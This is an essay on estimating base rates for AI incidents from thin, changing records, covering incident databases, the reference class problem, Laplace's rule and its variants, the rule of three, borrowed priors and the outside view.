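# Setting base rates for AI incidents when precedent is thin and changing

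## AI incidents, base rates and why the record is thin

A base rate is how often a kind of event happens, measured before considering what is special about a particular case. An insurer pricing fire cover for a house starts from how often similar houses burn. Forecasters, insurers and regulators now want the same starting point for AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. They can get a rough base rate for common, minor incidents, but mostly can't for serious ones. For example, an insurer might reasonably ask how likely AI is to cause at least 50 deaths in a single event during 2027.

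Nobody can look up this base rate, first of all because people disagree about what counts as AI. The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit collection of cases, drawn mainly from news reports. Its third entry concerns the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 189 and 157 people. The software followed fixed rules and was not trained on data, so many people would not call it AI. The decade from 2016 to 2025 contains at least two events of the required size if these crashes count, and possibly none if they don't.

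*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. Reasonable people will disagree about whether AI caused the deaths if officers approved a target that software proposed, so their incident counts will differ.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a template for making such questions precise: how many events of what kind occur, in what period, among which subjects, and given what opportunity for harm? Anyone filling it in has to decide how to treat the airliner and the air strike, but the template can't supply the missing events.

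### Terms

In April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway, which is an *incident* by any definition. A *near miss* is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't, such as when a Zoox robotaxi crossed into the opposing lane in August 2025 and stopped near oncoming traffic. The AI Incident Database includes both, and the yearly totals that Our World in Data (2026) republishes from it cover systems that "caused or nearly caused harm". Other collections use different definitions, so a count is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

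*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which an incident could occur, such as miles driven for a robotaxi or conversations for a chatbot. The *base rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure, so four collisions in two million miles is a base rate of two per million miles. The *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate, such as all robotaxi trips or only night trips in the rain.

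To get from a rate to a probability, forecasters usually assume a *Poisson process*, a model in which events occur independently at some rate per unit of exposure. With a constant rate λ and an exposure t, the chance of at least one event is

1 − e^(−λt).

If the two airliner crashes count, two events in ten years give a rate of λ = 0.2 per year, and the chance of at least one in 2027 is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. (This is slightly less than 20% because some years would have more than one event.) If the crashes are left out and nothing else counts, the same formula gives zero. The formula also assumes that events are independent, which these hardly were, since both aircraft crashed for the same reason within five months of each other.

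A *prior* is a probability distribution for the rate before the new data come in, and a *posterior* is the distribution afterwards. For example, an insurer might think a robotaxi fleet has either one or three collisions per million miles, with even odds. The fleet then drives a million miles without a collision. The probability of that is e^(−1), about 37%, at the lower rate and e^(−3), about 5%, at the higher one, so the insurer's probability for the lower rate should rise from 50% to 88%.

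Setting a base rate gets harder when the process is *non-stationary*, meaning the underlying rate changes over time. A software update that halves collisions per mile immediately makes last year's base rate too high.

### How large the record is

The most quoted totals come from the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, which takes them from the AI Incident Database. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives the total for 2023 as 149 incidents. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, from the 2026 edition of the Index. The database's numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026. Editors added 148 of those numbers between May and July, compared with 108 in the three months to January that an earlier roundup by Atherton covers.

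The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Its monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The monitor's average over recent months was then above 300. By November 2026 it listed about 18,935 entries.

Much of the gap comes from what each project counts. The OECD's software automatically gathers news stories and groups them into events, and its total includes hazards, which are situations that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. Its entries for one day in November 2026 include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and a report of Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-center parts. Neither describes a harm that had happened. At the AI Incident Database, human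 editors group reports into incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives 5,499 reports for 1,366 distinct incidents as of March 2026.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tried to make the collections comparable. They combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and the AIAAIC Repository, screened the OECD entries for harm that had actually occurred, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, with 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from the OECD alone. The gap is therefore smaller under a stricter definition, but it remains. Coverage of a single topic can differ even more. The 1,331 child-related cases behind *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) include 1,143 from the OECD and 47 from the AI Incident Database, a ratio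 of about 24 to 1.

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that figures for past years keep changing. In mid-2026, for example, editors added an entry on Google's failure to send urgent earthquake warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023. The AI Incident Database attributes a dip in 2022 to limits on data collection rather than to fewer incidents. Atherton similarly attributes a cluster of Kosovo cases in the summer 2026 batch to a deliberate search through local coverage.

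### What is left when the question is specific

Nine thousand incidents may sound like plenty for a base rate. Very few of them bear on a severe event of a particular kind.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, and it rates the severity of each entry on ten kinds of harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzes the tracker's 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of them were rated level 1 and only 10 were rated level 5, the highest level. High ratings are also rare in an older, smaller set of labels. Of the 99 entries for which the AI Incident Database displays an overall severity, 6 are labeled "severe", even though that label includes events in which a small number of people almost died.

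Even these small counts are uncertain, because they depend on severity ratings. The airliner entry is rated 4 out of 5 for direct physical harm, and it is unclear what would rate a 5. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but the result gives little reason to think that two careful people would pick the same "severe" cases from the database.

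Mengesha and colleagues asked a narrow question: in how many conversations per year do AI systems encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, among US users who seek support for such thoughts? They found two full matches in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Of the twelve, six were individual cases, three were safety tests that had drawn out bad responses, and three were composite stories that each stood for many conversations. They estimated that the entries represented 2 harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. More generally, Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that one incident number can cover a single harm or a whole media narrative about many. An annual rate based on entries therefore gives equal weight to records of very different scale.

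### The reference class problem

Better records would help with much of this, but a forecaster would still have to decide which past cases resemble the new one, and that choice can matter more than the data.

Suppose a hospital wants to let an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, book its appointments. The hospital asks how likely the agent is to leak patient records within a year. The figures below are invented, and each system has at most one leak.

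| Class to which the agent belongs | Systems observed for a year | Leaks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital software with access to patient records | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| AI agents with access to private data, any industry | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| AI agents in hospitals | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Agents from this vendor, any industry | 40 | 0 | 0% |

Every row describes the same agent correctly, and the answers run from 0% to 10%.

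In the 1876 edition of *The Logic of Chance*, John Venn wrote that each thing or event has "an indefinite number of properties or attributes observable in it", and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the probability that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman of fifty, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty have one survival rate and consumptives have another. Hans Reichenbach gave this problem its name in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). He held that to find the probability of an individual future event, one must first place it in a suitable class, and that different classes yield different probabilities. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

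That advice is sensible, and it rules out the first row because hospital software in general is a needlessly broad class. But it doesn't say how much reliability is enough, and ten hospital agents with one leak between them tell us very little. If the true rate were 1%, ten systems would still produce at least one leak about one time in ten. If it were 40%, they would produce one or none about one time in twenty. The advice also doesn't help us choose between hospital agents and this vendor's agents, because neither class contains the other. Data on this vendor's agents in hospitals would settle the choice, but there are no cases in that class.

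The philosopher Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that we can't solve the reference class problem just by giving up the idea that probabilities are frequencies. Someone who treats probability as a ratio of equally possible cases must still decide how to divide the cases. Someone who treats it as the degree to which evidence supports a claim must decide which evidence to use, and someone who treats it as a physical tendency must decide which set-up has the tendency. Treating probability as personal belief, constrained only by consistency, does avoid the problem, but in Hájek's view only by leaving it unclear why such numbers should guide anybody's decisions.

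Hájek's own proposal was to treat all probability as conditional. "The chance of a leak, given that this is a hospital agent" and "the chance of a leak, given that this vendor built it" are then two legitimate quantities that don't contradict each other. I think this is right, but Hájek conceded that it leaves a practical problem, because the hospital still has to act on one of the two.

 

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, but do not solve it for an individual case. The tools can therefore help a motor insurer with a million policies, but anyone estimating the chance of 50 deaths in one event in 2027 still faces the problem.

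### Few events, a moving rate, incomplete recording

Three separate difficulties run through all of this, and it pays to keep them apart, because a remedy for one often makes another worse.

Serious events are few, and a count of zero or one is compatible with a wide range of true rates, however carefully the rate is calculated.

The rate also changes. Suppose a kind of incident happened 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 times in five successive years. The average is 6.2 per year, but if the doubling continues, there will be 32 next year. A forecaster can drop the older years so the estimate is closer to the current rate, but that leaves even fewer events to count.

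Incident records are incomplete. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines how often each use causes harm, how much use there is, and how likely someone is to notice and report the harm. Growth in any of these could have produced the 55% rise from 233 incidents to 362. Widening the reference class adds more events, but some of them were recorded under different rules.

Asking experts doesn't avoid these difficulties, since experts need a starting point too. There are five main views on where to get one. Some forecasters use simple counting rules, which add a few imagined events to the real count so that an empty record doesn't yield a probability of zero. Others borrow a rate from a better-documented reference class, such as accidents in an older technology. A third group models the changing rate directly, by fitting a trend or giving old data less weight. Those who distrust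 the historical record altogether build an estimate from causes and test results, such as what a system can do, who can use it, and how often its safeguards fail. A fifth group holds that the evidence for some AI incidents can't support a single probability, and that forecasters should give a range or no number at all.

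## Estimating from few or no incidents with simple counting rules

A forecaster who knows little about a kind of incident except how often it has happened can put the count into a fixed formula and accept the result. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and someone who dislikes the answer has to dispute the count or the formula openly instead of quietly adjusting the estimate. This matters when a vendor wants a low number and a campaigner wants a high one. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, started from the reasonable requirement that two people with the same information should assign the same prior. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, add that a mechanical rule produces an estimate quickly, without drawing the forecaster into complicated choices.

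Simply dividing incidents by years won't do, since three years without a disaster would then imply that disasters can't happen.

### Laplace's rule

The classic fix, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, divides the past into T trials, such as years, and counts the number S that had an incident. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown probability p of an incident and that, before any data, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely (a *uniform prior*).

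If p were known, the chance of the observed sequence would be p^S (1 − p)^(T−S). After the data come in, each value of p therefore gets a weight proportional to that expression. The probability of an incident in the next trial is the average of p under those weights:

∫ p^(S+1) (1 − p)^(T−S) dp ÷ ∫ p^S (1 − p)^(T−S) dp = (S + 1)/(T + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. (For whole numbers m and n, the integral of p^m (1 − p)^n is m! n!/(m + n + 1)!, and nearly everything cancels.) Three quiet years give 1/5, or 20%, for the fourth. Two bad years out of three give 3/5. A plain average would give the same answers if the record contained two extra trials, one with an incident and one without.

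*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) describes the ridicule that followed Laplace's own illustration of the rule. Laplace took recorded history to be 1,826,213 days, each with a sunrise, and put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. Critics usually leave out his next remark, that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what causes days and seasons. Richard Price, who published Thomas Bayes's work on the same problem in 1764, also warned that such calculations "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature". Both men meant the method for cases where the count is the only information available.

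### Ten quiet years

Even then, the forecaster has to decide what a trial is. Sevilla and Erdil imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/3 for an earthquake in the next decade and 2/3 for another quiet one. Her assistant uses ten yearly trials and multiplies the chances of each further quiet year:

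11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or about 52%.

With N slices, the answer is (N + 1)/(2N + 1). Monthly slices give 121/241, and the answer approaches 1/2 as the slices get shorter.

The data are identical, so the disagreement must come from the priors. If all probabilities for a decade are equally likely, the chance of a quiet decade before any observation is 1/2. If all probabilities for a year are equally likely, that chance is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 10/11, or 1/11. The assistant therefore started out 91% sure of an earthquake within ten years, although it never chose that belief deliberately. An insurer that switches from annual to monthly records of AI incidents would change its prior in the same way.

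### Putting the prior on the rate

Sevilla and Erdil's remedy is to do away with trials and put a prior on the rate of a Poisson process. If incidents occur at λ per year, the chance of S incidents in T years is proportional to λ^S e^(−λT). Now take a prior whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1). Multiplying the two gives the posterior, up to a constant:

λ^(S+a−1) e^(−λT).

This is a *gamma distribution*, a standard distribution for an unknown rate, and it has the shape that S + a events in T years would produce. In other words, the prior adds a *virtual events* to the real count and no extra time. For any particular rate, the chance of no incident in the next t years is e^(−λt). Averaging that over the posterior gives

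∫ λ^(S+a−1) e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ ÷ ∫ λ^(S+a−1) e^(−λT) dλ = (T/(T + t))^(S+a),

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Only the ratio of T to t matters, so days and years give the same forecast.

The remaining choice is a, which is usually set to one of three values. Setting a = 1 makes every rate equally likely and matches Laplace's rule for a clean record as the slices become infinitely thin. Setting a = 0 gives the *scale-invariant prior*, under which a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 per year is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. Setting a = 1/2 gives the *Jeffreys prior*, which comes from a general method that produces consistent answers whether the forecaster works with the rate, its logarithm or the average gap between incidents.

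Jaynes argued for a = 0 by imagining two observers whose watches run at different speeds. If neither knows anything about the time scale of the process, both should use the same prior, and only a density of 1/λ keeps exactly the same form when the unit of time changes. But this doesn't settle which forecast to make, because all three candidates give forecasts that don't depend on the unit. For other values of a, changing the unit multiplies the density by a constant, which cancels when we calculate the posterior.

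Setting a = 0 also creates a practical problem, because a clean record then gives a 100% chance of no incident over any future period. Sevilla and Erdil considered adding one virtual event only when the count is zero, but then zero incidents and one incident would lead to the same forecast. They therefore recommend always adding it, which means a = 1, and accept that the resulting forecasts will be on the high side.

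### Three years of observation and one year ahead

Suppose a hospital group has used AI agents to book appointments for three years and wants the chance of at least one leak of patient records next year. Here T/(T + t) is 3/4, and the formula gives these answers:

| Leaks in three years | a = 0 | a = 1/2 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 13% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| 2 | 44% | 51% | 58% |
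| 5 | 76% | 79% | 82% |

With no leaks on record, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. For the hospital group's three years without a leak, the estimated chance of one ranges from zero to one in four, depending on whether the prior adds no imagined leaks, half a leak or a whole leak to the count. The highest and lowest estimates differ by 14 percentage points after two leaks and by 6 points after five, too little to change most decisions.

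Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, found the same sensitivity in medical data. Their example is a new dye for X-ray imaging, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. Statisticians call several priors "noninformative", meaning that they shouldn't much affect the result, but the 95% upper limit for the risk of a reaction ran from almost zero to 1.8% depending on which of these priors was used. Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody can call such an analysis objective. This weakens the main argument for counting rules, because a fixed rule is transparent but isn't neutral when the count is zero.

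The choice of prior may still matter less than the definition of the event. The earlier example estimates the chance that AI kills at least 50 people in a single event during 2027 from the ten years 2016 to 2025. The three priors give 17%, 21% and 25% if the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes count, and 0%, 5% and 9% if no events count. Changing the prior moves the estimate by up to eight or nine percentage points, while deciding whether the airliner's software was AI moves it by about sixteen.

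### The rule of three

Some people avoid choosing a prior by calculating how high the rate could be, given that nothing has happened. If incidents occur at a rate of λ per year, the chance of having none in T years is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, so with 95% confidence the rate is at most about 3/T. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it works for exposure of any kind. For example, an operator whose agents have run for a combined 300 months without an incident can put an upper limit on the rate of about one incident per hundred agent-months.

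Doctors use the rule of three for complications they haven't seen yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. If none of n patients had the complication and n is above 30, they give 3/n as the upper limit on its rate. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) write that if none of n patients had a given reaction, three of the next n still might.

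The limit is higher than a best estimate. For the hospital group, three years without a leak give a limit of one leak per year, which corresponds to a 63% chance of at least one leak next year, while the highest of the three Bayesian answers was 25%. Under the uniform prior, the 95% limit for the rate is also about 3/T, but the average rate is 1/T.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson point out in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* that people often compare the upper limit for a new procedure with the ordinary average for an old one. This makes the new procedure look dangerous until a lot of data has built up. In one of their examples, a national audit finds that 1 in 100 deaths from sepsis was avoidable. A hospital changes its treatment and then sees no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6%, which would fall to the old 1% only after 300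 patients without an avoidable death.

Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n) as a single best estimate after n clean trials, equivalent to adding two-fifths of a virtual event. For the hospital it gives 0.8%, which they take as a sign that the new treatment reduced the risk. That conclusion is too strong, because if the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had about a 60% chance of seeing no avoidable deaths in 50 patients. The estimate is reasonable for planning, but it is below 1% largely because of the formula. An AI company that announces that its new model is safer after 50 clean deployments may be making the same mistake.

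Using the upper limit as an estimate can also make a danger look smaller. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after the same screening program had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The more often the test wrongly flags healthy babies, the less likely she was to have the disorder. The rule of three puts that false positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000, and using that maximum gives her about a 2% chance of being ill. Winkler and colleagues instead used 1 in 14,000, the average of a posterior that drew on expert advice, which gives about a 5% chance.

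The same thing could happen with a monitor that watches AI agents for signs of data theft. If its operator assumes the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the test results, they will think a real alarm is probably false.

### Records that begin with an incident

People often start recording incidents because one has happened. Suppose a regulator opens a register on the day an AI agent first leaks hospital records, and two more leaks follow in the next four years. With a = 1, counting all three leaks gives a 59% chance of another leak in the following year, while leaving out the first gives 49%.

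The lower figure is correct, as Sevilla and Erdil explain. The register's first entry was certain to be a leak, whether leaks were common or rare, so that leak is not evidence of the rate. Price made the same adjustment in 1764 when he imagined a newcomer to the world watching the sun. He started counting from the second appearance because the first showed only that such a thing could happen.

If the regulator can establish that hospitals had been watching for leaks for six years before the first one, it can improve the estimate further. The record then covers ten years, and all three leaks count because its start date no longer depends on when a leak occurred. The estimate drops to 32%. Quiet years before the first incident are evidence, and a database that starts with the first incident omits them.

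Sevilla and Erdil's real example is earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. In mid-2022, they estimated the chance of another before 2030. A record that starts with the February 2010 earthquake contains two later ones in about twelve years. It gives 62% without a virtual event and 77% with one, which is the method they recommend elsewhere in the article. They also tried a longer record, which starts in 1906 and contains thirteen later earthquakes. With that record, adding a virtual event raises the estimate only from 56% to 58%.

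### Events that have never happened

Few serious AI incidents have a record like that, and for unprecedented ones the virtual event can be badly misleading. Suppose a model has been on sale for four weeks without a serious incident. With a = 1, the chance of at least one in the next 52 weeks is 1 − 4/56, or 93%. The Jeffreys prior gives 73%. Neither number is credible, because both calculations add an event (or half of one) to four weeks in which none happened. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the forecast period is much longer than the observation period. This seriously restricts its use for AI, because companies replace their models within months.

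*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* traces the problem to the uniform prior, which gives the range from 0 to 0.0001 the same weight as the range from 0.3456 to 0.3457. Many processes fail only in rare circumstances, so very small probabilities should get much more weight than a uniform prior gives them.

Sevilla and Erdil's formula removes the dependence on how we divide time, but the answer still depends on how we divide events. Suppose a regulator lists fifty kinds of AI disaster, none of which has happened in ten years of observation. Assigning one virtual event to each kind gives each a 9% chance of happening next year. If the kinds are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is then 99%, despite a decade with none. Treating the whole list as a single category gives 9%. The regulator could instead share one virtual event among the fifty kinds, but would then need a reason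 to share it equally.

Counting rules also assume that the event is possible. With any positive a, the formula's chance of no incident shrinks towards zero as the forecast period grows, so the formula implies that the event will eventually happen. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession (2024)* discusses the same feature of Laplace's rule, which makes it very hard to conclude from any number of observations that a pattern will always hold. Jaynes gave the example of a jar of an unknown chemical. A chemist who sees one sample dissolve in water will expect the rest to dissolve too, but Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance. Jaynes concluded that the rule's uniform prior suits someone who already knows that both outcomes are physically possible.

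To see the effect of that assumption, suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that some kind of incident is impossible, and otherwise uses Laplace's rule with yearly trials. Ten years without an incident are certain if it is impossible, but have a 1/11 chance if it is possible, so the probability that it is possible falls from 1/2 to 1/12. If it is possible, Laplace's rule gives a 1/12 chance of an incident next year. The overall probability is therefore 1/144, or 0.7%, compared with 8.3% for a forecaster who was certain from the start that the incident was possible.

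Defenders of counting rules can reply that the virtual event matters less as evidence builds up, and that a forecaster with good reason to expect a long wait should use that reason. Sevilla and Erdil agree, and recommend a better-informed prior wherever background knowledge is available, for instance one that takes the chance of an incident in the first year from similar technologies. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but it means the rules suit few cases, because hardly anyone who asks about a particular AI incident is as ignorant as Price's newcomer. A counting rule is more useful as a check. If an elaborate model gives a one-in-a-million chance of an incident next year and the record is three years without one, that estimate comes almost entirely from the model's assumptions, and the model's author should be able to defend them.

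### The constant rate

The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same, and extra data don't correct for a changing rate. In the earlier example of incidents that doubled every year from 1 to 16, the formula's expected number for the sixth year is (31 + a)/5, or 6.2 to 6.4 across the three priors. The choice of prior hardly matters with 31 incidents, but the forecast is only about a fifth of the 32 incidents that continued doubling would bring.

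Sempere (2023), in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, applied the rule to 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures, based on how long each had been open. A conjecture that has been open for 48 years, for example, gets a 1/50 chance of being solved in the next year. Adding up these chances, Sempere predicted that mathematicians would solve 6 to 16 of the conjectures within three years, 11 to 24 within five, and 23 to 40 within ten, with 90% confidence in each range.

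Sempere planned to become more skeptical of the rule if the results fell far outside its predictions, and perhaps to repair it by adding imaginary trials until its three-year forecast matched the results. The five- and ten-year results would then test the repaired rule. But AI systems have since begun to solve open problems in large numbers, which nobody could have predicted from the age of a conjecture. Adding imaginary trials can correct a bad prior but can't account for a change in how mathematics is done during the experiment.

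A forecaster can respond by counting incidents per unit of use instead of per year, or by dropping old years that no longer resemble the present. For rare incidents, dropping years has the awkward effect of raising the estimate. Suppose again that no AI event with 50 deaths has occurred. With a = 1, a record from 2016 to 2025 gives a 9% chance for a single later year. A forecaster might reasonably keep only 2023 to 2025, because AI before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a poor guide to AI now. The estimate then rises to 25%, solely because seven years without such an event were dropped.

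## Borrowing a prior from other technologies and events

A counting rule's virtual event isn't based on evidence about the world, so some forecasters borrow a prior from other records instead. AI agents have only a few years of history, but chemical plants, aircraft, medicines and computer networks have decades of it, including the years when each was new and poorly understood. Wars, famines and epidemics show how often events of any kind kill a large share of humanity. An analyst who sets these records aside because AI is different still needs a number and will probably base it on a story about how this particular system will behave, though psychologists have known for half a century that people trust such stories too much.

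### The outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), Kahneman and Tversky distinguished case data from base-rate data. For a new novel, the case data include its plot and author, while the base-rate data are the sales of similar novels. They argued that people rely mainly on case data, even when those data are scarce and unreliable. Scientists and writers, for example, keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after missing many deadlines.

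Forecasters underestimate the chance of failure partly because many small risks add up to a large one. A builder finishes on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten independent problems each have a 5% chance of occurring, there is a 40% chance that at least one will, even though each looks unlikely on its own. The same arithmetic applies when an operator reviews the ways an AI agent could leak data. Kahneman and Tversky advised forecasters to ask how similar projects usually turn out instead of trying to foresee how a plan might fail. Forecasters now call this the *outside view*, and reasoning from the details of the case the *inside view*. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) likewise traced overly optimistic forecasts to a habit of treating each problem as unique.

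In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes being too optimistic about a project of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. After a year of good progress, the members privately estimated how much longer they needed, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked one of them, an expert on school curricula, how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had given an optimistic estimate a few minutes earlier despite knowing this. The book took eight more years. Kahneman says it was a fluke that the outside view was so accurate in this case, and claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

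A forecaster can take the outside view without discarding what they know about the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the class average and moving only part of the way towards the intuitive estimate:

forecast = average + ρ × (intuition − average),

where ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which they convert into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 8,800 copies. A publisher with no skill at all should forecast 4,000 for every book.

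The same correction works for incidents. Suppose comparable AI deployments average ten incidents a year, and a vendor's engineers expect two a year from theirs. If such expectations have had a correlation of 0.3 with actual incident counts, the forecast should be 10 + 0.3 × (2 − 10), or 7.6.

Kahneman and Tversky hadn't tested the procedure systematically, and they thought some questions, such as when someone would find a cure for leukemia, had hardly any relevant base-rate data. But they noticed that changing the unit can sometimes create a reference class. For example, it is easier to compare the percentages by which two very different products exceeded their development budgets than to compare their development costs. An analyst who can't find a class for "leaks per hospital agent" might find one for the ratio of failures in the first year of use to failures in testing, which makers of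 software, drugs and aircraft could all measure.

### Adjusting a borrowed rate for a quiet record

A forecaster who has borrowed a rate also needs to know how far to lower it as years pass without the event. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked this out for a different question, the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2036. By AGI he meant software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He set aside what AI systems could already do and estimated the chance from little more than the fact that researchers had been trying since 1956 without success.

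Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 20%, but it also implies that the field's founders had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research usually takes would have rejected that number in 1956, so Davidson included that knowledge in the prior.

His method starts with a *first-trial probability* p, the chance of the event in the first year (or other trial), which the forecaster takes from reference classes. The forecaster then imagines a past record in which the event occurred v times in v/p trials, so that its frequency was exactly p. After n real trials without the event, the chance that the next trial brings it is the frequency in the imagined and real records combined:

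v/(v/p + n) = 1/(1/p + n/v).

With one virtual success (v = 1), the estimate is 1/(1/p + n). Laplace's rule is the case where p = 1/2. Unlike the counting rules for rates, this prior adds imagined time as well as imagined events, which keeps the estimate low.

The table shows the result after 20 quiet years. The last column comes from multiplying the chances of each further quiet year.

| First-trial probability | Chance next year | Chance within ten years |
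|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 1/320, or 0.3% | 3% |
| 1/30 | 1/50, or 2% | 17% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/22, or 4.5% | 32% |

Twenty years without an event cut the estimate that started at 1/30 by 40%, but the one that started at 1/300 by only 6%. Someone who expects an event about once in three centuries learns little from two decades without one. The two estimates would come within a factor of two of each other only after 240 years without an event. For a technology as young as AI, the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the borrowed rate.

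The more firmly a forecaster trusts that rate, the more virtual successes they should use. If p is 1/100, then 50 years without the event lower the estimate to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson considered the drop to 1/600 much too large and the drop to 1/105 much too small, and preferred to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

Borrowing a prior corrects the worst failure of the counting rules, which gave a model a 93% chance of a serious incident in the next year after four weeks on sale without one. Suppose that about one in thirty comparable products had a serious incident in its first year. With p = 1/30 and one virtual success, the model's chance is 3.3%. Dividing the year into weeks or months makes almost no difference, as long as the forecaster picks the weekly or monthly p that gives the same chance for the whole year.

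### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson used four reference classes. He considered ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build the most relevant, and listed 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the failures, he cautiously estimated a 25% chance within a century, which corresponds to p = 1/300. Inventions that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a p below 1/130. Mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170, from better data than any other class, but he thought solving a conjecture had little in common with building AGI.

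The fourth class was a check on the method. If researchers were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020, a high p for each would predict many breakthroughs. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5 breakthroughs in ten years, and concluded that p should be below 1/100.

He settled on a range for p from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He raised this to 8% after also counting trials by research effort and computing power, and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible. The mathematics is exact, but p is no more reliable than the reference classes used to estimate it. He called all the arguments for p fairly weak and said that others could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

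The formula also applies to AI incidents. Davidson thought it could apply to any event with a deeply uncertain yearly chance and no known deadline, such as a socialist revolution in the United States. But the value of 1/300 is based on how long ambitious research takes to succeed, so a forecaster of data leaks needs to estimate a different value from reference classes of leaks.

Incidents also differ from AGI in that they can happen more than once. After s events in n trials, the estimate becomes (v + s)/(v/p + n), so one leak in 20 years raises the 2% in the table to 4%. More work on AGI should bring it closer, since researchers are trying to build it. But developers are trying to prevent incidents, so more work on agents could make leaks more or less likely, depending on how much of it goes into safeguards.

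### Counting past catastrophes

For the most severe events, some forecasters use all of recorded history as their reference class. Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor. He found 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time, 51 of them since 1500. Eleven since 1500 killed at least 1% within a decade, a rate of about 2% per year. The chance of a catastrophe was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people it killed. Events that kill 10% of humanity should therefore occur at a rate of about 0.2% per year, or a 5% chance over 25 years.

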